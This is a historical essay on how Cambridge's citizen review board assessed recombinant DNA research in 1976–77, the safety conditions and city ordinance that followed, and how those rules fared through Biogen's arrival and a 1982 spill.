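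Sullivan also asked the universities for access that went beyond the study. He wanted the health commissioner or a representative to be able to attend every meeting of their biohazards committees. He also asked them to send the commissioner minutes, local safety rules, plans for containment facilities, a yearly summary of their work and advance notice of meetings. Branton said the commissioner was welcome.

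### Reading, witnesses and questions

The members began with background reading. Sullivan gave them the NIH guidelines and a large amount of material from both sides, and advised them to review it. They had time to do so, unlike the councillors in June.

The board members then heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. By comparison, the first council hearing had lasted about five hours.

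Park and Thacher write that the board met "biweekly" for over four months, which could mean every two weeks or twice a week. Cambridge Day reports two meetings a week over four months, and the board's total of a hundred hours supports this. Over about 35 meetings, that averages just under three hours each, a normal length for an evening meeting. Meeting every two weeks would have meant about nine meetings of eleven hours each.

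Some sessions were open to the public and others were closed. Closed sessions probably made it easier for members to admit they did not understand something, but residents could not see everything that influenced the decision.

The witnesses ranged from NIH officials and famous supporters of the research to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The technicians were useful because they were more likely than professors to know whether people in a P3 laboratory followed the rules day to day. Park and Thacher thought that hearing critics with technical knowledge also helped board members see that the experts' disagreement was partly political.

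Leber describes the questioning as cross-examination. All the members had a say in deciding which issues were still unresolved, so neither the chairman nor the witnesses controlled the agenda. Unlike the council, the board could return to a disputed point at its next meeting and question someone else about it.

In comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky described how the board treated the evidence. He wrote that many of the claims that the research was free of risk rested on assumptions, analogies, inferences from evolutionary theory and long extrapolations from a few results, rather than on hard data. Some members also doubted that results from tests done under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory.

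Matthew Meselson's public arguments that autumn are examples of what Krimsky had in mind. In a debate with George Wald at a Cambridge church, which Strike reported, Meselson pointed out that DNA constantly recombines in nature, and said that any new organism would face "a competitive struggle for every available ecological niche". The first argument, an analogy between natural and laboratory recombination, is reassuring only if the laboratory makes the same kinds of combination that nature does. The second relies on evolutionary theory, and it fails for the exceptional gene that helps the bacterium survive. So the members had good reason to ask for data, although a theoretical argument can still be strong when data are scarce.

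The doubt about ideal conditions was also well founded, since researchers had little experience using the weakened bacteria in everyday work. A layperson can raise this doubt without knowing any genetics, because it applies to almost any safety test.

Hayes told Dalton that the board had taken its extra safety conditions from the reports of other groups studying recombinant DNA, and he traced one condition to a study at the University of Michigan. Faculty there had been through a similar controversy in the spring of 1976, including a two-day public forum with experts from around the country. When specialists elsewhere have already written down the options, a lay panel needs only to understand and compare them, which is easier than designing them.

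Wald, who opposed the research, said afterwards that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Meselson was also impressed, but Wald's praise is better evidence because the board had just recommended what he had argued against.

Krimsky's general claims about how sensible and thoughtful the board was need more caution, because he sat on it and presented it as proof to sceptics that citizens could grasp a complex technical debate. Leber notes that reviewers of *Genetic Alchemy*, Krimsky's 1982 history of the controversy, accused it of bias for this reason. Leber also argues that Krimsky and other writers sympathetic to public participation turned Cambridge into something of a myth. These criticisms don't make Krimsky's description of the evidence wrong, and NIH itself had admitted how little data there was.

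### A citizens' court

Scheffler calls the board a "citizen[s'] court", and Cambridge Day reports that the members ran themselves like a jury and heard arguments from both sides. Unlike jurors, who mostly listen, the members read widely, questioned witnesses and chose their own issues. They also had no judge to keep out unreliable evidence and explain the law. Courts try to exclude jurors with a personal interest in the outcome, but every board member lived in the city that would bear the risk.

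Park and Thacher compared the Cambridge board with another proposal of the time, the "science court". Arthur Kantrowitz, the chairman of a research company near Boston, wanted panels of scientists to settle technical disputes by cross-examining the experts on each side about the facts. They would leave questions of value to others. The scientists could follow the technical details, but they would not ask why an expert might hold a particular view. Park and Thacher thought the Cambridge board was better because it could ask this. Scientists may overlook an assumption that everyone in their field shares, while a lay panel may miss a technical error that nobody points out.

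The choice of members also affected which consequences the board considered. Scheffler quotes a claim that its broad membership kept out an "empathy factor", meaning concern that the universities would lose money or researchers from a ban. A panel of scientists might well have felt this concern for their colleagues. Leaving it out made sense when judging whether the work was dangerous, since a university's finances don't affect the hazard from a bacterium, but is harder to defend when judging whether the risk was acceptable, which should involve weighing the harm a ban would do.

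### The campaign outside the meetings

The board's members lived amid the kind of lobbying and publicity from which courts usually try to shield jurors. Walter Gilbert recalled in *Testing ‘God’s Law’* that during the moratorium scientists set up counters on the street, met residents and "brought representatives of the city council to the laboratories". Supporters and opponents had booths at a market in Kendall Square, and professors argued on the radio. A group called the Safety for Cambridge Residents Committee wrote to the local paper that an accident could be worse than one in nuclear weapons testing, because death from a bomb would at least be quick.

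The debate between Meselson and Wald drew about 500 people. Wald said the Biological Laboratories were fifty years old and full of ants that nobody could get rid of, and that even the most basic precautions would require insect control. This was a practical objection that an inspector could have checked. He also said that scientists were asking the public to give them "the products of three billion years of evolution" to play with. This appealed to awe and distrust, but it did not help anyone estimate the chance of harm.

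The attention probably affected the board as well. Park and Thacher wrote that its members felt "the immense weight of world attention" and that no representative committee in that situation was likely to move far from the middle. This disappointed them because they wanted the board to examine who would profit from genetic engineering. But pressure towards the middle could also have kept the board from adopting Vellucci's demand for a guarantee.

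### The debate of 23 November 1976

On 23 November, four weeks before it reported, the board held its own debate on the hazards of the experiments. The event resembled Sullivan's "debating society", except that the advocates argued before the board instead of sitting on it.

By this time the members had been studying the subject for more than three months. They knew the vocabulary and had heard the main claims, so they were much better able than the councillors had been in June to notice when a speaker avoided a question. In a debate, opponents also have every reason to raise the best objections to each other's views, which a witness testifying alone can leave out.

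The format also has weaknesses, because it rewards people who speak well and pushes a dispute into two camps. Some of the most useful ideas at the council hearings, such as Petri's suggestion of a less crowded site, had belonged to neither camp. Cambridge Day says the supporters eventually prevailed with the board because they had "the more polished argument" and because the existing data was on their side, but only the data is a reason to think the research was safe.

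### Waddell on emotion and trust

Craig Waddell, a scholar of rhetoric, transcribed the debate. In *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process* (1990), he argued that emotional appeals played a vital role in the board's decision, even though people tend to think emotion has no place in science policy.

This built on a paper Waddell had presented at a conference in 1987. According to Bazerman's summary in *Rhetoricians on the Rhetoric of Science*, the paper mainly found that other kinds of persuasion had driven the board's decisions behind "a public facade of rational argument". Waddell described these in Aristotle's terms. Ethos is persuasion through the speaker's character, such as seeming honest, competent and well-meaning, and pathos is persuasion through the audience's feelings, such as fear of an epidemic or sympathy for the sick. On this view, the board based its decision partly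 on trust and feeling, then justified it in public by reason alone.

Waddell added that whether an emotional appeal seems appropriate depends largely on the character of the audience. A mother's fear for her children might seem irrelevant to a molecular biologist but highly relevant to a public health nurse. If Waddell is right, Sullivan influenced the outcome when he chose the members, because his choices affected which appeals would persuade the board.

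It is difficult to prove that feelings drove the decision. The members heard emotional appeals and technical arguments from the same people over the same months, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Memory is also a problem, because Waddell was still interviewing participants in 1988, when he spoke to Gilbert, and by then they had known the outcome for more than a decade. Krimsky's account, written within a year, puts much more emphasis on gaps in the data. But his comments were part of the public case for the board, and Waddell wanted to find out what lay behind that case, so they cannot settle the matter either.

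Waddell's description, even if correct, does not show that the board was irrational. People who cannot check a claim themselves have to decide whom to believe, and some facts about a speaker are real evidence of reliability. A witness who admits uncertainty or argues against their own interest deserves more trust. Park and Thacher pointed out that senior officials also rely on experts they find credible, and argued that ordinary people could do the same by asking what the experts stood to gain and what they had done for working people. The first question is a good test of an expert's reliability. The second is much less useful because, as Park and Thacher conceded, politically progressive experts would not necessarily be more reliable on the facts.

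Charm and fame are even worse guides to which witness to trust. Rae Goodell, a communication scholar who interviewed Ackermann and Vellucci in the spring of 1977, had studied how scientists become public figures. According to Leber's summary of her work, they became prominent less through their discoveries than through their skill with the mass media. A panel that trusted the best-known witness could therefore have been rewarding that skill.

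Emotion was also more relevant to one of the board's questions than to the other. Residents' fear of an epidemic had no bearing on how likely one was, but it was relevant to whether they should have to accept a small chance of one. So was sympathy for patients who might benefit from the research. Concealing the role of emotion is the greater problem. If trust in certain speakers or sympathy for certain people tipped the decision, residents who read only the published reasons could not judge whether it was deserved.

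The board completed its report on 21 December 1976 and sent it to the health commissioner, according to the Cambridge City Council's later ordinance. The acting commissioner reported to the council on 5 January 1977, so some accounts date the board's verdict to December and others to January.

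## What the board concluded and the conditions it set

### A unanimous recommendation to go ahead

All eight voting members agreed that the research should proceed in P3 laboratories, provided researchers followed the NIH guidelines and some additional rules. The eight included Krimsky, whose allies in Science for the People wanted much wider restrictions.

Accounts of the board's finding differ. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board found the research could safely take place, while The Economist wrote that the board considered neither the risks nor the advantages properly known. Both can be right if the board thought safety depended on the conditions it set. People can reasonably expect good barriers to contain an organism even if they do not know how dangerous it is. Scheffler also presents the extra restrictions as the board's response to uncertainty about the hazard.

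This reasoning fits poorly with the board's standard of proof "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard can't be met when the risk is unknown. Either the members thought the conditions made the remaining doubts unreasonable, or they relaxed the standard. The first explanation is more charitable, but it means the verdict was sound only if the conditions were adequate.

The board also wrote that scientists should not settle the "risks and benefits" of the research within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment", as Scheffler quotes it. King had told the council much the same in June. This claim concerns who should decide whether the risks are acceptable, though Sullivan had asked only about harm to public health.

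The first reactions, on 5 January 1977, were mostly warm. Wald credited the board with "sober judgement" but explained to Dalton why he still opposed the research. Vellucci thanked the members and said he hoped "the Nobel committee won't overlook Cambridge". Meselson thought "the spirit of the report was good" and hoped it would not "degenerate into politics". His one reservation was about the rule on weakened bacteria.

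Maxine Singer went further in a talk that March, which the U.S. House of Representatives reprinted in *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She said the report must "surely quiet doubts" about whether the public could deal intelligently with complex technical issues. Her praise is weaker evidence than Wald's, because the board had largely endorsed the guidelines she had defended before the council.

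### A safety manual and compulsory training

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) lists six conditions from the board's report. Hayes named the origin of only one. Some of the others resemble demands made by local critics and may have come from them.

One condition required each institution to write a manual of its procedures for recombinant DNA work at every containment level and submit it to a new city committee. It also made safety training mandatory for all laboratory staff. These requirements addressed human error. An airlock can't contain a live culture that someone pours down the sink, which King said had happened with *Salmonella* in his own laboratory.

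The NIH guidelines had left training to the scientist in charge of each experiment. In a statement that the U.S. House of Representatives printed with its 1977 hearings, Science for the People complained that this scientist, the principal investigator, "often does not enforce or even teach safety regulations". Its evidence came from a survey its members had run at MIT, which cannot show how common the problem was elsewhere. But the incentive to neglect training is easy to see, since training takes staff away from experiments. Cambridge instead made the institution responsible for the manual and let outsiders read it.

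A manual does not make anyone follow it. Lewontin's ambitious researcher, doing P4 work in a P3 room, could have known it by heart.

The manual was also the only obvious place for an emergency plan. Sullivan had put accidents on the board's agenda, but none of the six conditions covered plans for a fire, a spill or an infected worker, so each institution had to write its own.

### Technicians and an outsider on each committee

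NIH already required every institution to have a biohazards committee. The board wanted each committee to include people from a variety of disciplines, someone from the technical staff, and at least one community representative who had no tie to the institution and was approved by the city's Health Policy Board.

This condition addressed the conflict of interest that Clem and King had criticised. Technicians could tell a committee what actually happened at the bench, and outsiders had no experiments of their own at stake. According to a library note to the Cambridge City Council ordinance, the city went beyond NIH's requirements by including technician members and making training mandatory.

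Science for the People had wanted safety committees to include students, technicians, custodians, dishwashers and secretaries. The board asked for less. A single outsider could not outvote the professors, but could ask them awkward questions and report the answers to the city. City approval of the outsider made it harder for a university to choose someone sympathetic to it. The technician was in a weaker position, because they might work for a scientist whose proposal the committee was reviewing.

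### Weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment

The most important technical condition required all experiments in P3 laboratories to use an NIH-certified host-vector system of at least EK2 level. It addressed the danger that bacteria would escape despite the airlocks and safety cabinets. Hubbard considered such escapes inevitable.

The rule changed nothing for many experiments, because NIH already required both P3 and EK2 for shotgun experiments with DNA from birds or from mammals other than primates. It had an effect where NIH would have accepted P3 with EK1. For example, NIH generally let researchers lower one of the two barriers by a level if they used purified mammalian DNA free of harmful genes, so they could choose either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Cambridge allowed only the first of these options.

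NIH allowed most shotgun experiments with plant DNA at P2 with EK1. Read literally, the condition would have required EK2 bacteria as well if a researcher moved one of these experiments into a P3 laboratory for extra protection.

Hayes told Dalton that the board included the rule because members felt some P4 experiments might later be downgraded to P3. He thought it added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The worry was realistic, since NIH planned to review its guidelines at least once a year. If NIH moved an experiment from P4 with EK2 to P3 with EK1, Cambridge would still require the weakened bacteria. The rule would not help if NIH moved the experiment down to P2.

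Meselson thought the requirement excessive. He said the board's rules "would be safe for p-4 experiments", and he did not think any of the other twelve research sites with NIH funding had such a requirement. The comparison with other sites shows that Cambridge was unusually strict, but those sites could have been too lax. His first point is stronger, because if EK2 bacteria in a P3 room gave enough protection for the most hazardous permitted work, the board was asking for more than the less hazardous work needed. But this depends on how well EK2 systems performed in practice, and researchers had little experience with them.

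Hayes probably underestimated the trouble. By January 1977 NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and bacteria that need unusual nutrients are less convenient to grow. After the ordinance passed, David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city forbade research he wanted to do that was "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Scheffler, who quotes the letter, does not say which rule blocked the work, but it may have been the city's ban on more hazardous experiments. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, was unsympathetic to such complaints. He thought a lack of safe enough organisms was "a motivation to create them". That was reasonable in the long term, but it did little for a scientist competing with laboratories in other cities.

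The idea came from the University of Michigan. According to Hayes, a study there had recommended the precaution at all four levels of physical containment, but the university's regents limited it to P3 and P4, partly to save money. Cambridge adopted the same limit. One could argue for the opposite rule on safety grounds, because weakened bacteria matter most where the physical barriers are poor, as in a P1 laboratory that the public may enter. However, NIH assigned experiments to P1 and P2 because it thought them less dangerous.

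### How many bacteria would survive a spill

The ordinance required NIH certification and set no survival figure of its own, so it relied on the official EK2 limit of one survivor in 100 million. That limit applies to a genetic marker on the vector, so a "survivor" here means a cell that still carries the vector.

Suppose that a technician drops a flask with one litre of culture, and that each millilitre contains a billion bacteria, a plausible density for a well-grown culture. The calculation is:

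1. 1,000 millilitres × 1 billion cells per millilitre = 1 trillion cells.
2. 1 trillion cells ÷ 100 million = 10,000 survivors.

The same density gives these results for other volumes:

| Volume spilled | Cells released | Expected survivors at the EK2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 millilitres (a small droplet) | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 10 millilitres (a test tube) | 10 billion | 100 |
| 1 litre (a flask) | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
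| 10 litres | 10 trillion | 100,000 |
| 1,000 litres (an industrial tank) | 1 quadrillion | 10 million |

For the droplet, an expected 0.1 survivors means roughly a one-in-ten chance that any cell survives.

The figures rest on five assumptions: every cell carries the vector, the system only just meets the limit, the bacteria survive as well on a floor or in a sewer as under the test conditions, nobody disinfects the spill, and the survivors do not multiply. Prompt disinfection would make the real number much lower. The number would be higher if a foreign gene helped the bacterium or if the bacterium survived better in a sewer than in the laboratory test.

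Each of the ten thousand survivors could cause an infection only if the other steps in the feared chain of events also occurred. But the EK2 limit is a survival rate, so the number of survivors it allows grows with the volume of culture. Scheffler writes that academic researchers generally used less than ten litres, while drug companies' mass production would involve thousands.

### Pure strains and antibiotic tests

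Institutions also had to check that their host bacteria were a pure strain. This supported the EK2 rule, because NIH certified particular weakened strains and a culture can pick up ordinary bacteria from a person or a lab bench.

Even slight contamination could matter a great deal. If one cell in a million in the spilled litre were an ordinary gut bacterium that had acquired the recombinant plasmid, the spill would release a million hardy cells carrying the foreign DNA, a hundred times the 10,000 survivors that the EK2 limit allows. This is a pessimistic case, since researchers chose plasmids that transfer poorly. But the survival figure of one in 100 million applies only to cells of the certified strain.

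The same condition required tests of whether the new organisms resisted antibiotics commonly used in medicine, which addressed the best-supported of the original fears. Some resistance was inevitable, because researchers used resistance genes to find the cells that had taken up a plasmid. Tests could reveal unintended resistance, and a doctor could use the results to choose a drug that would still work if a laboratory worker fell ill.

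The condition did not say what should happen if a laboratory found its bacteria resistant to several important drugs. The laboratory met the requirement by doing the test, although the city committee could consider the result when it reviewed the work.

### Gut bacteria and unusual illnesses

Two conditions concerned laboratory workers' health. Institutions had to make every attempt "in good faith", within the limits of available technology, to find out whether the host bacterium or any part of it survived in their workers. This included monitoring their intestinal bacteria. Institutions also had to investigate all unusual illnesses among people who worked with recombinant DNA and report them in detail to the city's health commissioner.

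The monitoring rule addressed the fear that workers would carry *E. coli* out of the building in their intestines. A laboratory could look for the plasmid by growing a stool sample on the antibiotic that the plasmid resists, which would kill most other bacteria. Many people already carry resistant bacteria, however, so any growth would need further tests. The K-12 strain also normally passes through the bowel without settling, so a sample taken too late would miss it.

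Even so, this was the condition most likely to produce new knowledge. The scientists had no data on the effects of carrying recombinant genes in human gut bacteria. Negative results could not have proved the work safe, but finding a plasmid in a worker's gut would have been clear evidence that containment had failed, possibly before anyone was ill. The condition was hard to enforce because an institution could do very little and still say that it had tried in good faith with the technology available. It also did not specify whether a worker could refuse.

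Under the NIH guidelines, the scientist in charge had to report accidents. The illness rule went further because it covered infections that nobody had connected with an accident, and the information went to a public official outside the institution. Its usefulness depended on the word "unusual", which the ordinance did not define. A strange and severe infection would qualify, but an ordinary stomach upset probably would not, even though a gut bacterium with a toxin gene would be likely to cause one. The rule would also have been little help against cancer, which might appear decades later and look like any other case.

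### The ordinance of 7 February 1977

The council passed the ordinance 9–0, and the conditions took effect the next day. "All recombinant DNA experiments" in the city now had to conform strictly to the NIH guidelines and the local additions. This wording covered both companies and universities regardless of who funded the work, which closed the largest gap in the federal rules for research in Cambridge.

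Singer acknowledged that gap in her March talk. She said that NIH had no authority to enforce its rules on work done without federal money and, as "a principal research sponsor", was not an appropriate agency to do so. Clem had raised a similar objection in June.

The ordinance also banned experiments that the NIH guidelines classed as more hazardous than those requiring P3 with EK2. This ruled out most shotgun work with primate DNA, even in a P4 laboratory. The ban partly answered Vellucci's question about moving the work to an unpopulated area, since the most hazardous experiments would have to be done elsewhere, though P3 work could stay in a dense neighbourhood.

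Laboratories in Cambridge had to follow any tightening of the NIH guidelines, but if NIH assigned an experiment to a lower containment level than it had in June 1976, the new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had to review and approve the experiment first. For instance, if NIH had decided that a primate shotgun experiment needed only P3 with EK2, the ceiling would no longer have blocked it, but the committee still could have. This gave residents some protection against premature relaxation, but it also meant that good evidence of safety would not automatically reduce the restrictions.

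The committee consisted of the health commissioner, the chair or another member of the Health Policy Board, and at least three people appointed by the city manager. The ordinance did not require any of them to be a biologist. The committee was to review all research proposals, visit laboratories and receive regular reports from the institutional committees. It also had to develop a way for staff to report violations, which would do more than a manual to catch the researcher Lewontin had described.

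Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. A full year of fines would have totaled $73,000, about 15 percent of the $500,000 that NIH had provided for Harvard's laboratory. A wealthy university or company could have paid that, so closure was the more serious threat, especially for companies, which had no NIH grant to lose.

Opinions differed on how much stricter Cambridge's standards were than those of NIH. Time's *Doomsday* called them only slightly stricter, and The Harvard Crimson's later account agrees. Chalfen wrote that, as far as he knew, "no other locality in the country (or the world)" had such prohibitions. The city's rules barred scientists from cloning primate DNA at P4, but for those who already planned to use EK2 bacteria in a P3 laboratory, they mainly added paperwork, training and health checks.

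### What the council changed

Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that councillors considered 17 amendments to the draft ordinance that evening and passed 14. They passed all eight that came from the board's report, so the other six must have come from elsewhere.

It is harder to say which six. The ordinance attributes the six conditions on manuals, committees, bacteria and health to the board. Dalton also traces the city committee, a sanitary rule and the ceiling at P3 with EK2 to the board's report. The sanitary rule required P2 and P3 premises to be free of rodents and insects, and may partly reflect Wald's complaint about the ants in Harvard's Biological Laboratories. Councillors therefore most likely added the fines, the power to close a facility and the approval rule for downgraded experiments. The approval rule may still have come from the board, since Hayes had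 raised the same worry about downgrading.

The numbering also suggests late additions, since the rules on pests, penalties and banned experiments appear at the end of a list of the city committee's duties, where they do not belong. In other places the council seems to have copied the board's advice without turning it into legal language. Institutional committees "should" be broad-based, for example, while laboratories "shall" use EK2 systems at P3. A university's lawyer could have argued that the rule on committees was only a recommendation.

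The councillors also argued angrily about whether the universities should pay for monitoring, according to The Economist. The final text authorised the city manager to staff the new committee and did not charge the universities for it, though they had to pay for their own manuals, training and tests.

The vote was unanimous even though Vellucci strongly opposed the new law. He first proposed a complete ban on the research. When that failed, he voted with the others, then filed an affidavit recording his opposition. He also read out a letter to Senator Edward Kennedy requesting a congressional investigation and an end to NIH funding for the research.

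Ackermann, who had chaired the subcommittee that reviewed the board's proposals, called the research worthwhile. She said that the city could not stop it, because scientists who could not work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. This was a weak argument against a ban. Harvard and MIT had just observed a seven-month moratorium, and scientists who would ignore a ban could ignore the EK2 rule too. A more realistic concern was that they would move to proper laboratories in other cities, but that would still have reduced the exposure of Cambridge residents, which was what Sullivan had asked the board to consider.

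### What the board left out

The board did not address whether scientists should ever engineer human beings. It set aside what it called "philosophical issues" because they fell outside its instructions. During the study, a Harvard Crimson editorial, *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976), had urged the board to call for a federal debate on the ethics of genetic engineering.

The board read its instructions correctly. Sullivan had asked about public health in Cambridge, and experiments on *E. coli* at Harvard did not alter human genes. He had allowed the members to look further but had not required it. Restraint also made practical sense, because a city can inspect laboratories within its limits but has little control over what people elsewhere eventually do with the knowledge. Singer argued in March that scientists and the public should discuss such applications in a broader setting, with even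 wider participation than the safety question had received.

The board did not always keep to its limits, however. It said that the scientific establishment should not settle the risks and benefits alone, which was a political judgment that Sullivan had not asked for either.

The omission of commercial use is less clear-cut. The ordinance covered experiments by companies, and the condition on manuals extended to any institution that proposed to "use the recombinant DNA technology". But none of the six conditions dealt specifically with manufacturing. They set no limit on volume and no special rules for large quantities of waste, although a 1,000-litre tank could release a hundred times as many surviving organisms as a 10-litre culture. Sullivan's instructions did not require the board to cover manufacturing, because they concerned proposed P3 research and no company had yet asked to build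 a plant in Cambridge. The council returned to the question only in 1980, when it asked the city to study manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

The board had more reason to consider deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, later told The Harvard Crimson that people at the time "completely ignored" the possibility of bioterrorism and worried almost entirely about accidental release. A dangerous organism made on purpose could plainly have had an adverse effect on public health in Cambridge, so the subject was within Sullivan's main question. The ordinance made the NIH ban on cloning the most dangerous disease organisms and toxins binding on everyone in the city, which offered some protection. But someone intending harm would not have submitted a proposal to the committee, and the EK2 rule would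 not have stopped them from choosing a hardier bacterium.

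## How the conditions worked in practice, from 1977 to today

### Harvard's P3 laboratory

The laboratory that had started the dispute was also the first big test of the new rules. Harvard had planned to finish it in June 1977, but in November *DNA Lab Completion Postponed* (Dahl, 1977) reported that scientists could not use it until at least the following spring, because Harvard was renovating the rest of the building and still had to change the air exhaust system. The city caused little of this delay. In the meantime, Walter Gilbert's group worked in MIT's P3 laboratory.

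The Cambridge Biohazards Committee, which the ordinance had created to oversee the research, toured Harvard's finished laboratory in October 1978. Chira reported in *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory* that it cost $600,000. Committee members questioned Harvard's safety officer, Macy Koehler, about accidents and about the system that filtered waste from the drains. Clem and Vellucci had raised the same two subjects in 1976 without getting good answers. The precautions seemed extensive to the chairman, Donald Dressler, but he said the committee had to consider "even improbable accidents such as senseless acts of vandalism". One member had missed the tour, so the committee waited a few days before deciding. It had approved the laboratory by 21 October, when Chira (1978) reported in *Send In The Clones* that Harvard was about to open it.

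Harvard built the laboratory, and researchers began work there on the night of 31 October 1978, as Gil (1978) reported in *A Scientific Race*. One team, Gilbert's, was trying to make bacteria produce insulin. The other, led by the biochemist Helga Doty, studied how cells turn genes on and off. In 2025, the host of the Distillations podcast said that Harvard never built the laboratory, and the zoologist Matthew Cobb said in the same episode that the rooms became offices. Gil's account is much better evidence than a recollection nearly fifty years later, because Gil wrote it two weeks after the opening and named the people involved.

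The mistaken version probably comes from later events. In December 1978, soon after the city's inspection, NIH relaxed its guidelines so far that none of Harvard's planned experiments needed a P3 laboratory. Both teams had already moved in by then, although Leber places the change before Harvard finished the rooms. Harvard had therefore spent $600,000 on a facility that federal rules required for only about two months. Gilbert hoped scientists would find other uses for it, such as growing animal cells and viruses. It may well have become offices later, as Cobb says.

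### Harvard's push for a federal override

While Harvard was building the laboratory, it was lobbying Congress to take away the city's power to regulate the research. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a House bill that would have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone, including companies, and overridden local rules. A city that wanted stricter standards would have had to apply to the federal health secretary. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard withdrew its support for the bill when an amendment weakened the override. The chairman of the House subcommittee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill.

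Michael Brewer, who worked on government relations for Harvard, argued that overlapping rules wasted researchers' time and that scientists should not have to choose a university by its city's regulations. Workers in one Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued a discovery that a University of California group made in the spring of 1977 if the rules had not stopped them. Their claim is hard to check, and Harvard had no P3 laboratory of its own then anyway.

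Brewer's argument supports a national standard, but it does not show why that standard should also be the maximum. Congress could have set a minimum and let cities add to it, as Senator Kennedy wanted. A White House official took a similar view and said Cambridge "seems to have worked out a liveable compromise".

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, but none passed. Cambridge kept its rules, but companies in most other places still had no binding rules.

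Cities gained a stronger legal position in the mid-1980s. Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm, sued over a local ban on toxic chemicals it was studying for the Department of Defense. According to Scheffler, the state's highest court upheld the ban, ruling that federal legislation did not prevent stricter local health rules and that health authorities did not have to give reasons for a regulation. A city could therefore restrict research without first studying it for months, as the review board had.

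### The committee's decline

The Cambridge Biohazards Committee started slowly. None of its members had served on the review board. Dahl reported that ten months after the ordinance passed, Dressler was still asking former board members for "guidance and help as to what our role should be". Hayes suggested that the committee inspect laboratories and occasionally sit in on the universities' own safety meetings.

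Harvard followed the condition on institutional committees. By 1978 its biohazards committee for arts and sciences included the laboratory employee and community member the board had asked for, along with an undergraduate, a graduate student, a postdoctoral researcher and only one faculty scientist. Koehler sat with them as safety officer.

A case at Harvard Medical School showed that a university's internal system could let unapproved work go unreported, which is why outsiders might be useful. Charles Thomas, a researcher there, was accused of doing experiments that needed more containment than his laboratory had. Harvard reported the matter to NIH only after a local citizen had complained. The school and NIH both concluded that Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines but had lacked NIH approval for the experiments. The Medical School is in Boston, where the Cambridge ordinance did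 not apply, so the case is not evidence of how well the city's committee worked.

In December 1978, NIH relaxed its guidelines and moved many experiments to lower containment levels at once. Under the 1977 ordinance, the city committee had to approve each of these experiments, so the change should have made it very busy. Supporters of the change cited new tests of weakened *E. coli* and said that scientists had at first exaggerated the danger. Jonathan King, who had testified against the research in 1976, accused NIH of "weakening the guidelines without any scientific criteria whatsoever". One scientist predicted that the difference between federal and local rules could start another fight between Harvard and the city.

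That fight never came, but probably not because the committee managed the change well. Scheffler found that the committee's chair warned in the spring of 1979 that, with so many members gone, there would be "no duly constituted committee" to enforce the rules. A 1978 ordinance had also repealed the rules by accident, and the city apparently did not notice until 1980, when Biogen, a company that wanted to open a laboratory, pointed it out. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) gives a slightly different version, in which the city left the rules out of its annually published bylaws. If the repeal came before October 1978, the committee inspected Harvard's laboratory under rules that were no longer law.

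The lapse made little difference to the parts of the ordinance that copied the NIH guidelines, because Harvard and MIT had to follow the guidelines to keep their grants. But only the city could enforce the board's additions. Scheffler's history, which draws on government archives and company records, mentions no fines or closures. It also gives no results from the monitoring of workers' gut bacteria, and there is no good evidence that the universities ever did this monitoring properly.

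### Biogen and the 1981 ordinance

Gilbert co-founded Biogen, which grew out of a 1978 meeting of scientists in Geneva. The company was at first more inclined to avoid Cambridge's rules than to follow them. Gilbert feared the rules would delay his work, so he used his connections through the company to do important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. When Biogen began planning an American laboratory in January 1980, an investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit what the company could do there.

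Biogen asked the committee for permission anyway. James Sullivan, still the city manager, revived the committee and told it "not to obstruct such activity" but to write guidelines in conversation with the company. In 1976, by contrast, he had wanted a panel that would always put public safety first.

The review board also met again, and in December 1980 it questioned Biogen's president. Its inquiry found a hazard that the NIH guidelines did not cover. Many homes and businesses near the site had wooden sewer pipes that were more than a hundred years old and known to leak into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would drain into these or into newer concrete pipes. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer, which was still much cheaper than hauling it away. Finding the problem took knowledge of East Cambridge rather than genetics, and the solution worked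 whether or not the bacteria were dangerous.

The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one. The 1977 rules had set no special conditions for large volumes. The Harvard Crimson reported that the new rules allowed large-scale research and manufacturing under the NIH guidelines, with annual inspections, health checks for employees and advance warning of riskier work. Companies and Harvard had to share the cost of a professional enforcement staff. "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" asked Councillor Saundra Graham. The cost-sharing requirement settled the old argument over who should pay and gave the city a source of money for enforcement, which it had lacked when the committee became inactive.

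Vellucci cast the only vote against. He said such work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people, and he worried about "red ants, fruit flies, fleas, and mice". The council required laboratories to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects, although Hayes objected that this was impossible in buildings that housed experimental animals.

The council also gave Biogen what it most wanted by requiring an annual inspection instead of an annual public review of its permit. Biogen had accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it objected to the review because the city could then have shut down a building that had cost millions.

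### The spill of June 1982

In 1982 Biogen applied to build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria in volumes a hundred times the city's limit at the time. No residents objected at the hearings. Then, on 4 June, a technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink.

At the EK2 limit of roughly 10,000 survivors per litre of dense culture, about 190,000 of the bacteria in five gallons (about 19 litres) would survive. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous, but its president had to take water samples from nearby sewers and answer questions from city officials.

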